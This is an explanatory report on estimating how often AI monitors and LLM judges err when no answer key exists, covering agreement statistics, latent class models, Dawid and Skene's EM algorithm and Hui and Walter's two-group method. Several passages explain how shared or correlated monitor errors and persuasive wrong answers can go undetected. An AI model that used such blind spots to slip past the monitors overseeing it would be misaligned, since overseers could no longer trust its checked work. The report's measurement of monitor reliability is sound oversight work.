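# Estimating the error rates of AI monitors without ground truth

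## What does it mean to estimate a monitor's error rates without an answer key?

Companies and researchers increasingly use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. One model writes code, answers a question or carries out a task, and another model judges whether the result is correct, whether it is harmful, or whether it is better than another answer. Researchers often call the second model an LLM judge, after the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots. In this report, "monitor" means any AI system that checks another's work, and "item" means each output that a monitor reviews.

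Monitors make mistakes, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how often. The usual way to find out is to test the monitor on items whose quality people already know and count its wrong verdicts. That requires an answer key, which many of the outputs that monitors review don't have. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the adoption of AI judges has outpaced the scrutiny of their reliability and validity.

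Suppose a software company's AI agent has proposed 220 changes to a program. Each of three monitors reads every change and either flags it as bad or passes it. The company has all of these verdicts, but nobody has established the correct verdict on each change, which statisticians call the ground truth. Can the company still work out how far to trust each monitor?

### Two error rates

Suppose first that the company did have the fourth column. It could then sort monitor A's verdicts into a two-by-two table. The counts below come from a worked example for medical tests in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), but the arithmetic is the same for monitors.

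| | Truly bad | Truly good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| A passes | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad items that the monitor flags, here 44 of 51, or 86%. The other 14% is its miss rate. Specificity is the share of truly good items that it passes, here 168 of 169, or 99.4%, which leaves a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. The base rate, which epidemiologists call prevalence, is the share of all items that are truly bad, here 51 of 220, or 23%.

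A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between the two error rates. In an experiment reported in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which elements of a ten-point checklist were present in short science answers, each written to include some elements and omit the others. The model was wrong in 4.7% of its verdicts, but it accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. The overall error rate was 4.7% because a little under half of the elements were absent. With the same two error rates, a batch of nearly empty answers would push the overall figure towards 10%. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better from one batch to another, though not perfectly. The FDA warns that a study that leaves out difficult cases makes a test look more accurate than it is.

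A monitor does better than chance only if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. A monitor that flags 30% of items at random has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so its verdicts are worthless. Real monitors can come close to this limit. The smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accepted 78.6% of the wrong answers in one test. Its two error rates summed to 0.908, so its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.092.

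Filling in such a table requires a gold standard, a method whose verdicts everyone treats as correct. In medicine this might be a biopsy or a long follow-up. For AI outputs it is usually a careful human reviewer, who may also be wrong.

### Agreement and accuracy

Without a gold standard, the company can still compare the columns it has. Here is how monitor A lines up with monitor B, again with the FDA's counts:

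| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| A passes | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 44 | 176 | 220 |

The two give the same verdict on 211 of the 220 changes, a raw agreement of 95.9%. Some of that would happen by luck. Since A flags 45 changes and B flags 44, two monitors that scattered their flags at random would both flag about 4% of the changes and both pass about 64%, and so would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this expected agreement:

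kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

That gives a kappa of (0.959 − 0.677) / (1 − 0.677), or 0.87. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.87 looks excellent.

The next table restores the ground truth. It groups the changes by the pair of verdicts they received and counts the bad ones in each group. The first scenario comes from the FDA. The second is invented and differs only in the number of bad changes that both monitors passed.

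| Verdicts | Changes | Bad, first scenario | Bad, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| Only A flags | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only B flags | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both pass | 171 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 220 | 51 | 105 |

In the first scenario, A catches 86% of the bad changes and B catches 78%. In the second, A catches 42% and B 38%, and each gives the wrong verdict on roughly three changes in ten. The company's spreadsheet is the same in both scenarios, with 95.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.87. Correcting for chance agreement does not help, because kappa still counts the 60 bad changes that both monitors passed as agreements. When two or more monitors give the same wrong verdict on an item, statisticians call that item a shared error.

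Agreement measures reliability, which is whether another monitor, or the same monitor on another day, would give the same verdict. Accuracy is whether the verdict is right. Low agreement proves that some verdicts are wrong, since two opposite verdicts cannot both be correct, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that the verdicts are right.

Agreement also changes with the base rate. The FDA quadruples the number of healthy people in its two-test example without changing how either test behaves on the sick or on the healthy. Raw agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, while kappa, calculated from the same counts, falls from 0.87 to 0.81. Walter and Irwig (1988) reviewed the medical methods in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* and concluded that direct estimates of the error rates are preferable to any index of agreement wherever such estimates are feasible.

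More elaborate reliability statistics have a similar problem. Zhu computed the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, a statistic from exam research that measures how consistently the elements of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the AI judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. Zhu points out that the two figures are this close partly by coincidence, since the first would have been about 0.47 if the judge's mistakes had been random instead of clustered. Even so, the 0.52 reflects the set of answers and can't be used to grade the judge.

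### Twenty-one AI judges against human labels

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. It compared the judges with human labels rather than with one another, so its kappa gives some information about accuracy if the labels are right. Raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark. The average gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, where people had picked the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. It was about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, and about 10 on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

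The headline MT-Bench figure probably exaggerates the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for three possible verdicts. At that level, a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.78, yet they report about 0.48. Ties seem to explain the discrepancy. The raw figure excludes items that people called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers describe different sets of items.

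JudgeBench is a cleaner example of the same point. A small model, Qwen 3 8B, matched 64.5% of the labels there. Guessing between the two options would match about half, so the formula for kappa gives 0.29, almost exactly the reported 0.289. The model's score is therefore less than a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

The same model had the most consistent verdicts of all those tested for consistency, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparisons. But its verdicts depended on the order of the two answers. The share of wins for the first position was 19 percentage points away from the 50% that an impartial judge would give. Rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge can match people's preferences fairly well and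 still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results are for models as they stood that spring, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or cut to a minimum where they had any.

### Why the answer key is missing

Norman and colleagues had labels, but a company with 220 unreviewed changes may lack them because checking costs too much. Although a senior engineer could examine every change, the company bought monitors to avoid that expense. It can still pay for a small verified sample, which is a set of items whose true status someone has established without using the monitors' verdicts. Similarly, when the reference method for a medical test is sound but impractical, the FDA recommends applying it to a subset of patients and correcting the estimates for how those patients were selected.

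In other cases, nobody can check the monitor's verdict, for example because the output is a research plan whose flaws no available expert would spot, or code too intricate for any reviewer to follow. For diagnostic tests with the same problem, the FDA suggests asking whether a panel of experts could construct a standard. If not, it tells manufacturers to report agreement and not to call the result sensitivity or specificity. With no verified sample to test an estimate against, any confidence in it has to come from the assumptions behind it.

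Some items have no single right verdict. Two careful people may disagree about whether a comment is toxic without either being mistaken, because the answer depends on the cultural setting. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. The common practice is to make each rater choose one option and then combine the choices into one label per item. Guerdan and colleagues prove that these forced choices hide which options the raters found reasonable, even if the raters make no mistakes, unless the options include "both". They prefer asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. In a case study on toxic comments with five commercial models, standard validation picked a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one their approach picked. However, their data contained only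 forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic".

Models can agree with each other often even on items that may have no single correct verdict. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had people and AI models label whether later papers had answered, advanced, merely raised again or ignored each of 90 research questions in astronomy. The two human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.17. Two leading models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave identical labels on 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. Mao blames the label scheme, which left even careful readers too much room for interpretation, and notes that certifying the models by their agreement with each other would have overstated their reliability threefold. Statistical methods for estimating error rates from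 verdicts do not solve this problem, because they assume that each item has one correct verdict, whether or not anyone knows it.

### Treating the truth as an unknown

Those methods are much older than AI. In 1837 the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson used French court statistics to estimate how often jurors voted correctly, without an independent record of who was guilty. Around 1950 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld took up a related problem with survey answers, which reflect attitudes that no one can observe directly. The need was most pressing in medicine, where Walter and Irwig reported that about a third of published evaluations of diagnostic tests had no well-defined gold standard. They estimated the error rates of three radiologists using only the radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 asbestos workers. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent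 class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold et al., 2023) lists tuberculosis, schistosomiasis and influenza among the infections that still lack a perfect test.

A panel of AI judges has the same structure as a panel of radiologists but costs far less to convene. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies a model published by Dawid and Skene in 1979 to AI judges. Dawid and Skene tried the model on five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The 2026 paper also uses a simpler index of doubt, based on how evenly the panel splits. This index is zero whenever the panel is unanimous, even if every judge is wrong.

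What the radiologists, the anaesthetists and the AI judges share is the latent class model. "Latent" means hidden: the model treats the true status of each item as an unobserved fact and explains the visible verdicts by that fact together with each monitor's error rates. Write π for the base rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. For monitors A and B, the model predicts that the share of items which both flag is

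π × Se(A) × Se(B) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp(A)) × (1 − Sp(B))

The first term covers bad items that both monitors catch, and the second covers good items that both wrongly flag. Every other pattern of verdicts has a similar formula. The statistician then looks for the base rate and error rates that best reproduce the patterns in the spreadsheet. Two monitors leave too many unknowns for this unless the statistician makes further assumptions or adds a second group of items, as Hui and Walter's method does.

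The multiplication relies on a strong assumption, conditional independence. Among items with the same true status, one monitor's verdict must give no information about another's. If A misses a bad change, B must be no more likely to miss it than any other bad change. Keddie and colleagues explain that medical tests often violate this assumption because severe cases are easier for every test to detect, so several tests miss the same mild ones. Software bugs also range from obvious to subtle. Statisticians call errors that cluster on the same items correlated errors, and the FDA's example contains them. Of its 51 truly bad items, A misses 7 and B misses 11. Under conditional independence, they would share one or two of those misses, but they share six.

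## When do patterns of agreement fix the error rates?

Suppose for now that the monitors satisfy conditional independence. The counts in the company's spreadsheet then follow the multiplication formula of the latent class model, and we need to work backwards from them to the base rate and the error rates. This is impossible with two monitors, because many different sets of error rates lead to the same counts. Three monitors are usually enough, and the calculation can be done by hand.

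Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value uniquely under the stated assumptions. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, assume the exact frequency of every pattern of verdicts is known and ask whether those frequencies determine the error rates. If two sets of error rates predict the same frequencies, collecting more verdicts cannot show which set is correct. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, note that even an infinite sample is sometimes insufficient when the tests are imperfect.

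### Two monitors leave a range of answers

Two monitors, A and B, review 1,000 items. Both flag 80 of them, A alone flags another 20, B alone flags another 20, and neither flags the remaining 880. The table gives two explanations for these counts, and both satisfy conditional independence exactly.

| | Monitors only miss bad items | Monitors only raise false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 12.5% | 8.0% |
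| Sensitivity of each | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity of each | 100% | 97.8% |
| Both flag (80 items) | 80 bad | 79.5 bad, 0.5 good |
| Only A flags (20) | 20 bad | 20 good |
| Only B flags (20) | 20 bad | 20 good |
| Neither flags (880) | 5 bad, 875 good | 880 good |

If the monitors only miss things, there are 125 bad items. Each monitor catches 80% of them, and both catch 64%, or 80 items. If the monitors only raise false alarms, there are about 80 bad items, and each monitor also flags 2.2% of the 920 good ones. The 40 items on which A and B disagree are all bad in the first case and all good in the second. A company that rejected every item with at least one flag would be right about all 40 or wrong about all 40, and it couldn't tell which from its records.

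Mixtures of the two explanations also fit the counts. For example, a base rate of 10%, with a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 98.8%, gives the same counts. If both monitors beat chance, the counts limit the base rate to between 8% and 12.5% and each monitor's sensitivity to at least 80%. But more items of the same kind would never narrow the base rate to a single value.

Two monitors' patterns of agreement can't fix their error rates because there are more unknowns than free counts. Their verdicts form four patterns, and since the four counts must add up to 1,000, only three are free to vary. There are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each monitor. In general, R monitors give 2R + 1 unknowns and 2^R − 1 free counts (Hui and Walter, 1980, *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*).

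| Monitors | Unknowns | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Treating the more trusted monitor as a gold standard removes two unknowns but biases the other monitor's estimated error rates. If A's verdicts count as the truth, B catches 80 of 100 bad items and passes 880 of 900 good ones, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97.8%. Hui and Walter warn that ignoring the standard's false alarms exaggerates the other test's miss rate, and ignoring its misses exaggerates the other test's false-alarm rate. Here, B looks worse than it is whether the monitors only raise false alarms, in which case its true sensitivity is 100%, or only miss bad items, in which case its true specificity is 100%.

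Adding real information is sounder. If an earlier study had established A's two error rates, only three unknowns would remain, and the three free numbers would determine them. Hui and Walter's solution uses a second group of items with a different base rate. A statistician can also supply a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what seems plausible before anyone looks at the data. Software will then return a definite answer, but the candidate solutions fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, caution that even a large sample may not overcome the prior in such a model. They recommend running the analysis with several priors and comparing the results.

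### How a third monitor solves the problem

With three monitors, there are seven unknowns and seven free numbers. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) solves the seven equations explicitly, and the steps below follow its argument with slightly different notation.

Write f(A) for the share of all items that A flags, which anyone can read off the spreadsheet. Define J(A) as how much more often A flags a bad item than a good one:

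J(A) = Se(A) − (1 − Sp(A)) = Se(A) + Sp(A) − 1

A perfect monitor has a J of 1, and a monitor that flags at random has a J of 0. With π as the base rate, simple algebra gives A's rate of flagging on each kind of item:

Se(A) = f(A) + (1 − π) J(A)

1 − Sp(A) = f(A) − π J(A)

So A flags bad items more often than its overall rate, by (1 − π)J(A), and flags good items less often, by πJ(A).

Now take two monitors. Their covariance is the share of items that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other:

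cov(A,B) = f(AB) − f(A) f(B)

Under conditional independence, the bad items contribute π × (1 − π)J(A) × (1 − π)J(B) to this figure. The good items contribute (1 − π) × πJ(A) × πJ(B), which is also positive because both monitors fall below their overall rates together. The sum simplifies to

cov(A,B) = π(1 − π) J(A) J(B)

A and B therefore agree more than chance predicts only because both respond to the same hidden fact. The same formula holds for A and C and for B and C. Multiplying the two covariances that involve A and dividing by the one that does not makes J(B) and J(C) cancel:

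cov(A,B) × cov(A,C) / cov(B,C) = π(1 − π) J(A)²

Pepe and Janes explain why this makes sense. If A and B are accurate and C is poor, A and B will agree strongly with each other and weakly with C. The formula then assigns high values to A and B and a low one to C.

Only the base rate is still missing, and it comes from the one number not yet used, the share of items that all three monitors flag. Statisticians turn it into a third central moment, here called T:

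T = f(ABC) − f(AB) f(C) − f(AC) f(B) − f(BC) f(A) + 2 f(A) f(B) f(C)

T is the average, over all items, of the product of the three monitors' departures from their usual flag rates. Bad items push this product up and good items push it down, and under conditional independence the total is

T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) J(A) J(B) J(C)

Dividing T by the square root of the product of the three covariances removes every J, provided the monitors beat chance. Call the result V:

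V = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π))

π = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − 1/(4 + V²))

The minus sign applies when V is positive. (The 2005 paper has a plus sign inside the square root, which would make the base rate larger than 1 or smaller than 0.) Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why the base rate should depend on V alone. Skewness may explain it, because how lopsided the flags are indicates how rare the bad items are. If half of the items are bad, the monitors' joint departures above and below average balance out, and T is zero. If bad items are rare, a few items get many flags while most get slightly fewer than average, and T is positive.

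Suppose that three monitors review 10,000 items. All three flag 1,032 items, each pair alone flags 328, each monitor alone flags 712, and none flags 5,848. Each monitor's flag rate is then 24%, and each pair jointly flags 13.6%. The rest is arithmetic:

covariance = 0.136 − 0.24² = 0.0784

T = 0.1032 − 3 × 0.136 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.24³ = 0.0329

V = 0.0329 / 0.0784^1.5 = 1.5

π = 1/2 − √(1/4 − 1/6.25) = 0.2

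J = √(0.0784 / 0.16) = 0.7

sensitivity = 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.8

false-alarm rate = 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.1

The monitors have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 20% of the items are bad, which are the values used to generate the counts. Without the third monitor, the verdicts from A and B would have been consistent with any base rate from 12% to 42%, and any sensitivity for A from 57% to 100%.

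Applied to the three radiologists' chest X-ray readings, the formulas match the estimates that Walter and Irwig found numerically. The first, second and third radiologists missed an estimated 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of the men who truly had thickening of the lung lining, and the estimated base rate was 5.4%. The first radiologist's miss rate is identifiable but hard to estimate from these data. Its standard error is 11 percentage points, so the readings are compatible with a true rate of 10% or 40%.

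With seven equations for seven unknowns, there is also no information left to check the assumptions. Pepe and Janes stress that data from three tests cannot show whether conditional independence holds. Walter and Irwig recognized this problem in their own example, where the second radiologist may have been less accurate than the other two, or the first and third may have shared errors that made the second look less accurate. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the published version of Pepe and Janes's work, concludes that the estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails.

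### The mirror image

The 10,000 verdicts have a second solution, in which 80% of the items are bad and each monitor flags 10% of the bad items and 80% of the good ones. It predicts the same counts because it only swaps the labels "good" and "bad". Statisticians call this label switching or label swapping. Every solution of the model has a counterpart in which π becomes 1 − π, each sensitivity swaps with the matching false-alarm rate, and each J changes sign.

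No pattern of verdicts can exclude the twin. Walter and Franco (2008) studied three laboratories that tested the same DNA samples. In *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation*, they say that choosing between a solution and its twin is usually easy in practice, since a sensitivity of 90% is far more plausible than a false-positive rate of 90%. The usual rule is to require that the monitors beat chance. Requiring this of one monitor is enough, as Hui and Walter do for their standard test, because the signs of the covariances then determine which of the others beat chance. Knowing that fewer than half of the items are bad would also exclude the twin.

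This assumption is almost always safe for X-rays or DNA tests. It is riskier when monitors judge work that is too hard for them. Three monitors that all preferred persuasive wrong answers to clumsy right ones could produce the same pattern of verdicts as three good monitors, and the formulas would give both groups the same low error rates.

### Where the solution breaks down

The formulas divide by covariances, so they fail when a covariance is zero. A covariance can be zero because a monitor flags at random. If C does this, J(C) is zero, and so are T and C's covariances with A and B. The company learns that C is worthless, but with only A and B left, it can find only a range of possible error rates for them.

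A weak monitor causes nearly the same problem. The smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* has a J of 0.092, barely better than chance. If it replaced C in the example above, its covariance with A would be about 0.010, and on a batch of 220 changes the sampling error would be about as large. Swartz and colleagues call such cases nearly nonidentifiable, meaning that different parameter values predict almost the same frequencies.

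The other cause is a base rate close to 0 or 1. Every covariance contains the factor π(1 − π), which is 0.16 at a base rate of 20% and 0.0099 at 1%. If there were no bad items, excellent monitors would show no covariance, just like random ones. At a base rate of 1%, the company's 220 changes would include about two bad ones, too few to estimate a miss rate. This problem is common when monitors look for rare failures.

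Real counts can also give impossible results, such as a false-alarm rate below zero. When this happens with their own formulas, Hui and Walter advise searching numerically for the best-fitting values within the permitted range.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Explicit formulas become unwieldy with more monitors or more than two possible verdicts. The usual method is then the one that Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed for patient records. It looks for the base rate and error rates that make the observed verdicts most probable. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden truth and re-estimating everything else:

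1. Give each item a starting probability of being bad. A common choice is the majority vote, with 1 for items that most monitors flag and 0 for the rest.
2. Use these probabilities as a fractional answer key. The base rate is their average. A monitor's sensitivity is the total probability on the items it flags, divided by the total on all items. Its specificity comes from the same calculation with the probabilities of being good.
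3. Use the new base rate and error rates to recalculate each item's probability of being bad, with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For an item that A and B flag and C passes, step 3 multiplies π by Se(A) × Se(B) × (1 − Se(C)) to get the weight for "bad". It multiplies 1 − π by (1 − Sp(A)) × (1 − Sp(B)) × Sp(C) to get the weight for "good". The item's probability of being bad is the first weight divided by the sum of both. An accurate monitor's verdict moves this probability further than a poor monitor's, so one accurate monitor can outweigh two poor ones.

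On the 10,000 items from the worked example, the probabilities develop like this:

| Monitors that flag the item | Items | Majority vote | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,032 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Two | 984 | 100% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| One | 2,136 | 0% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| None | 5,848 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

With the majority vote as the answer key, each monitor's estimated sensitivity is 83.7%. This is too high because each monitor's own vote helps decide the majority. After one more round of the algorithm the estimate is 81.2%, and it then moves slowly towards the true 80%. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as a "slow but sure" way to reach the answer. The effect of using the majority vote was larger for the radiologists. The first radiologist's estimated miss rate was 14.5% using majority readings and 23.5% using the full model.

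The starting point also affects where the algorithm ends. If every item begins with the same probability, step 2 gives every monitor a J of zero and step 3 changes nothing, so the algorithm is stuck. If the starting guess is the reverse of the majority vote, the algorithm ends at the mirror image. Starting from the majority vote therefore implicitly assumes that the monitors beat chance. With two monitors, many solutions fit equally well, and the algorithm stops at whichever one it reaches, without indicating that there are others.

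Even in an identifiable model, the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The computer scientist Michael Jordan and colleagues address this by using matrix algebra to calculate a good starting estimate for EM. According to the user's guide for the statistical software Stan, the model also adapts fairly easily to data in which some raters have not rated every item, as when a company runs its most expensive monitor on only part of a batch.

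### When counting is not enough

A model can have at least as many free numbers as unknowns and still not be identifiable, so the table of unknowns and free numbers can't establish that a model is identifiable. *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* (Jones, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) reports that people commonly make the mistake of thinking that enough free numbers guarantee identifiability. The statistician Leo Goodman had refuted this belief in 1974.

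Patterns of agreement can fail to fix the error rates even when they supply more numbers than there are unknowns. Allman and colleagues describe Goodman's counterexample, which translates to four monitors and three kinds of item, such as good, subtly bad and blatantly bad. Each monitor has its own flag rate for each kind, which makes 12 unknowns, and the shares of the three kinds add two more. The frequencies of the four monitors' joint flag patterns supply 15 free numbers for these 14 unknowns. But varying the unknowns in every possible way produces only a 13-dimensional set of frequency tables, because some of the equations repeat information that others contain. The unknowns can therefore shift together without changing any predicted frequency.

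The same thing happens with two tests whose errors are correlated. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) cites this case from Jones and colleagues. Applying the tests in three populations gives nine free numbers for nine unknowns, yet there is no unique solution. Each population's results are a mix of two fixed profiles, one for sick people and one for healthy people, so the results for all populations lie on a single line. Two populations already determine that line. A third adds only one number, its position on the line, but it also adds one unknown, its prevalence.

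The standard check is to calculate how much each predicted frequency changes when each unknown changes slightly. If some combination of small changes leaves every frequency the same, the model is not identifiable. As Duan, Cao and colleagues (2020) point out, passing this check establishes only local identifiability, which means no other solution lies close by. The three-monitor model passes even though it has a second, mirror-image solution, because that solution is far from the first.

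### More kinds of item, more monitors

Allman and colleagues use a theorem about three-way tables of numbers, which the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s, to prove a general result about how many monitors are enough. Kruskal's condition gives each of three monitors a score for how well it separates the kinds of item. With r kinds, the solution is unique apart from relabelling if the scores add up to at least 2r + 2. With two kinds, good and bad, a monitor scores 2 if it flags them at different rates and 1 if it flags them at the same rate. The required total is then 6, so all three monitors must be informative, which is the same condition the covariance formulas gave.

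Larger panels reduce to this case. Allman and colleagues sort the monitors into three teams and treat each team's combined verdicts as one verdict with more possible values. They show that three yes-or-no monitors are enough for two kinds of item, five for three or four kinds, and seven for up to eight. The guarantee is "generic", meaning that it can fail for exceptional error rates, such as those that give a J of exactly zero, but randomly chosen error rates have zero probability of being exceptional.

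Fewer monitors can be enough if each one chooses among more verdicts. With three kinds of item, three monitors that each answer "good", "subtly bad" or "blatantly bad" are enough to fix the error rates, while Goodman's four yes-or-no monitors were not. For a company that already pays for three monitors, asking each for a finer verdict may be cheaper than adding two more monitors.

The theorem takes the number of kinds as known, but someone has to choose it. *Improving interpretation of latent class models for diagnostic tests* (Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual choice of two is too simple when the tests do not all measure the condition of interest. Its simulations show that ignoring differences in what the tests measure can bias the estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. The same could happen if two of the company's monitors checked whether a change works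 and the third checked whether it is secure. "Bad" could then mean either broken or insecure, and a model with a single hidden status would have to merge the two.

Choosing tests that work differently makes conditional independence more plausible because the tests are less likely to share errors, but it also makes it less certain that they all measure the same thing. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, for example, assumed that its three typhoid tests were conditionally independent because each detects a different biological target.

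## How can two groups of items replace a third monitor?

Two monitors checking one group of items leave a range of possible error rates, but a second group can narrow that range to a single answer. In the earlier example, two monitors flagged the same 80 of 1,000 items and disagreed on another 40. Those counts could equally come from monitors that only miss bad items or from monitors that only raise false alarms. The number of disagreements would differ if the same monitors checked another 1,000 items, half of which were bad. If they only miss bad items, each would catch 80% of the 500 bad ones, and they would disagree on 160. If they only raise false alarms, they would have fewer good items to flag by mistake, and they would disagree on about 22. The company can tell misses from false alarms without knowing that half of the new items are bad, because it can see that flags have become more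 common and count the disagreements.

Hui and Walter turned this idea into a general method, in which the same two monitors review every item in two groups with different base rates. Each monitor must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, and the two monitors must be conditionally independent within each group. The groups can be parts of one population, such as men and women.

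### Six numbers for six unknowns

Each group supplies three free numbers, so two groups supply six. There are also six unknowns: two error rates for each monitor and a base rate for each group. The second group helps because it adds three numbers and only one unknown. If the error rates could differ between the groups, the second group would add five unknowns and would not help.

The solution uses J again, which is how much more often a monitor flags a bad item than a good one. A's flag rate in group 1 is

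f₁(A) = 1 − Sp(A) + π₁ J(A)

Subtracting the same equation for group 2 removes the false-alarm rate:

d(A) = f₁(A) − f₂(A) = (π₁ − π₂) J(A)

The covariance between the two monitors' verdicts is π₁(1 − π₁) J(A) J(B) in group 1, here called c₁, and c₂ is the same expression for group 2. Dividing the covariances by d(A) d(B) cancels both Js and leaves two equations for the two base rates:

u = (c₁ − c₂) / (d(A) d(B))

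v = (c₁ + c₂) / (d(A) d(B))

π₁ − π₂ = 1 / √(1 + u² + 2v)

π₁ + π₂ = 1 − u (π₁ − π₂)

J(A) is then d(A) divided by the difference between the base rates, and the error rates follow from the flag rates. These equations rearrange Hui and Walter's published solution. In them, group 1 is the group with more bad items, and knowing which group that is also rules out the mirror-image solution.

If the base rates are equal, d(A) and d(B) are both zero and the formulas divide by zero. The two groups then have the same expected counts, so the second only repeats the three numbers the company already had. This is why the company can't create the two groups by splitting a single batch at random.

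### Two skin tests for tuberculosis

Hui and Walter tried the method on the Mantoux test, then the standard skin test for tuberculosis, and the newer Tine test. One group came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
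| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

The Mantoux test was positive for 3.2% of the school group and 69.4% of the sanatorium group, a difference of 0.662. The difference for the Tine test was 0.658. The covariances were 0.186 in the sanatorium and 0.024 in the school district, so u is 0.372, v is 0.481 and the gap between the base rates is 0.690. The rest of the solution follows:

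| | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, school district | 2.7% | 0.7 |
| Base rate, sanatorium | 71.7% | 1.3 |
| Mantoux miss rate | 3.4% | 0.7 |
| Mantoux false-alarm rate | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Tine miss rate | 3.1% | 0.6 |
| Tine false-alarm rate | 1.6% | 0.6 |

An earlier study gave both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. This is encouraging, but the patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, so the check is not fully independent. It also covers only misses, because all the patients were ill.

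Hui and Walter write that conditional independence is reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their own tests rely on swelling on the arm after 48 hours. An infected person whose skin doesn't react would test negative on both, and shared errors of this kind can bias the estimates.

The example was also easy, because the base rates of 3% and 72% are so far apart that a much cruder method gives nearly the same answer. That method treats the Mantoux test as perfect and estimates the Tine test's false alarm rate from the school district (1.7%) and its miss rate from the sanatorium (3.4%). Hui and Walter's method is most useful when no such extreme groups exist.

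### Judges and juries

Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the method to criminal trials in 1998, with the judge and the jury as the two tests. Their data came from a survey of more than 3,500 American jury trials in the 1950s. It included 411 trials for burglary or car theft with a verdict from both the jury and the judge. The two crimes served as the two groups, on the assumption that the share of guilty defendants differed between them but the error rates did not. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, reports the results:

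| | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge convicts a defendant who is not guilty | 0.0% | 39.9 |
| Judge acquits a guilty defendant | 1.2% | 1.5 |
| Jury convicts a defendant who is not guilty | 0.9% | 8.9 |
| Jury acquits a guilty defendant | 19.2% | 4.4 |

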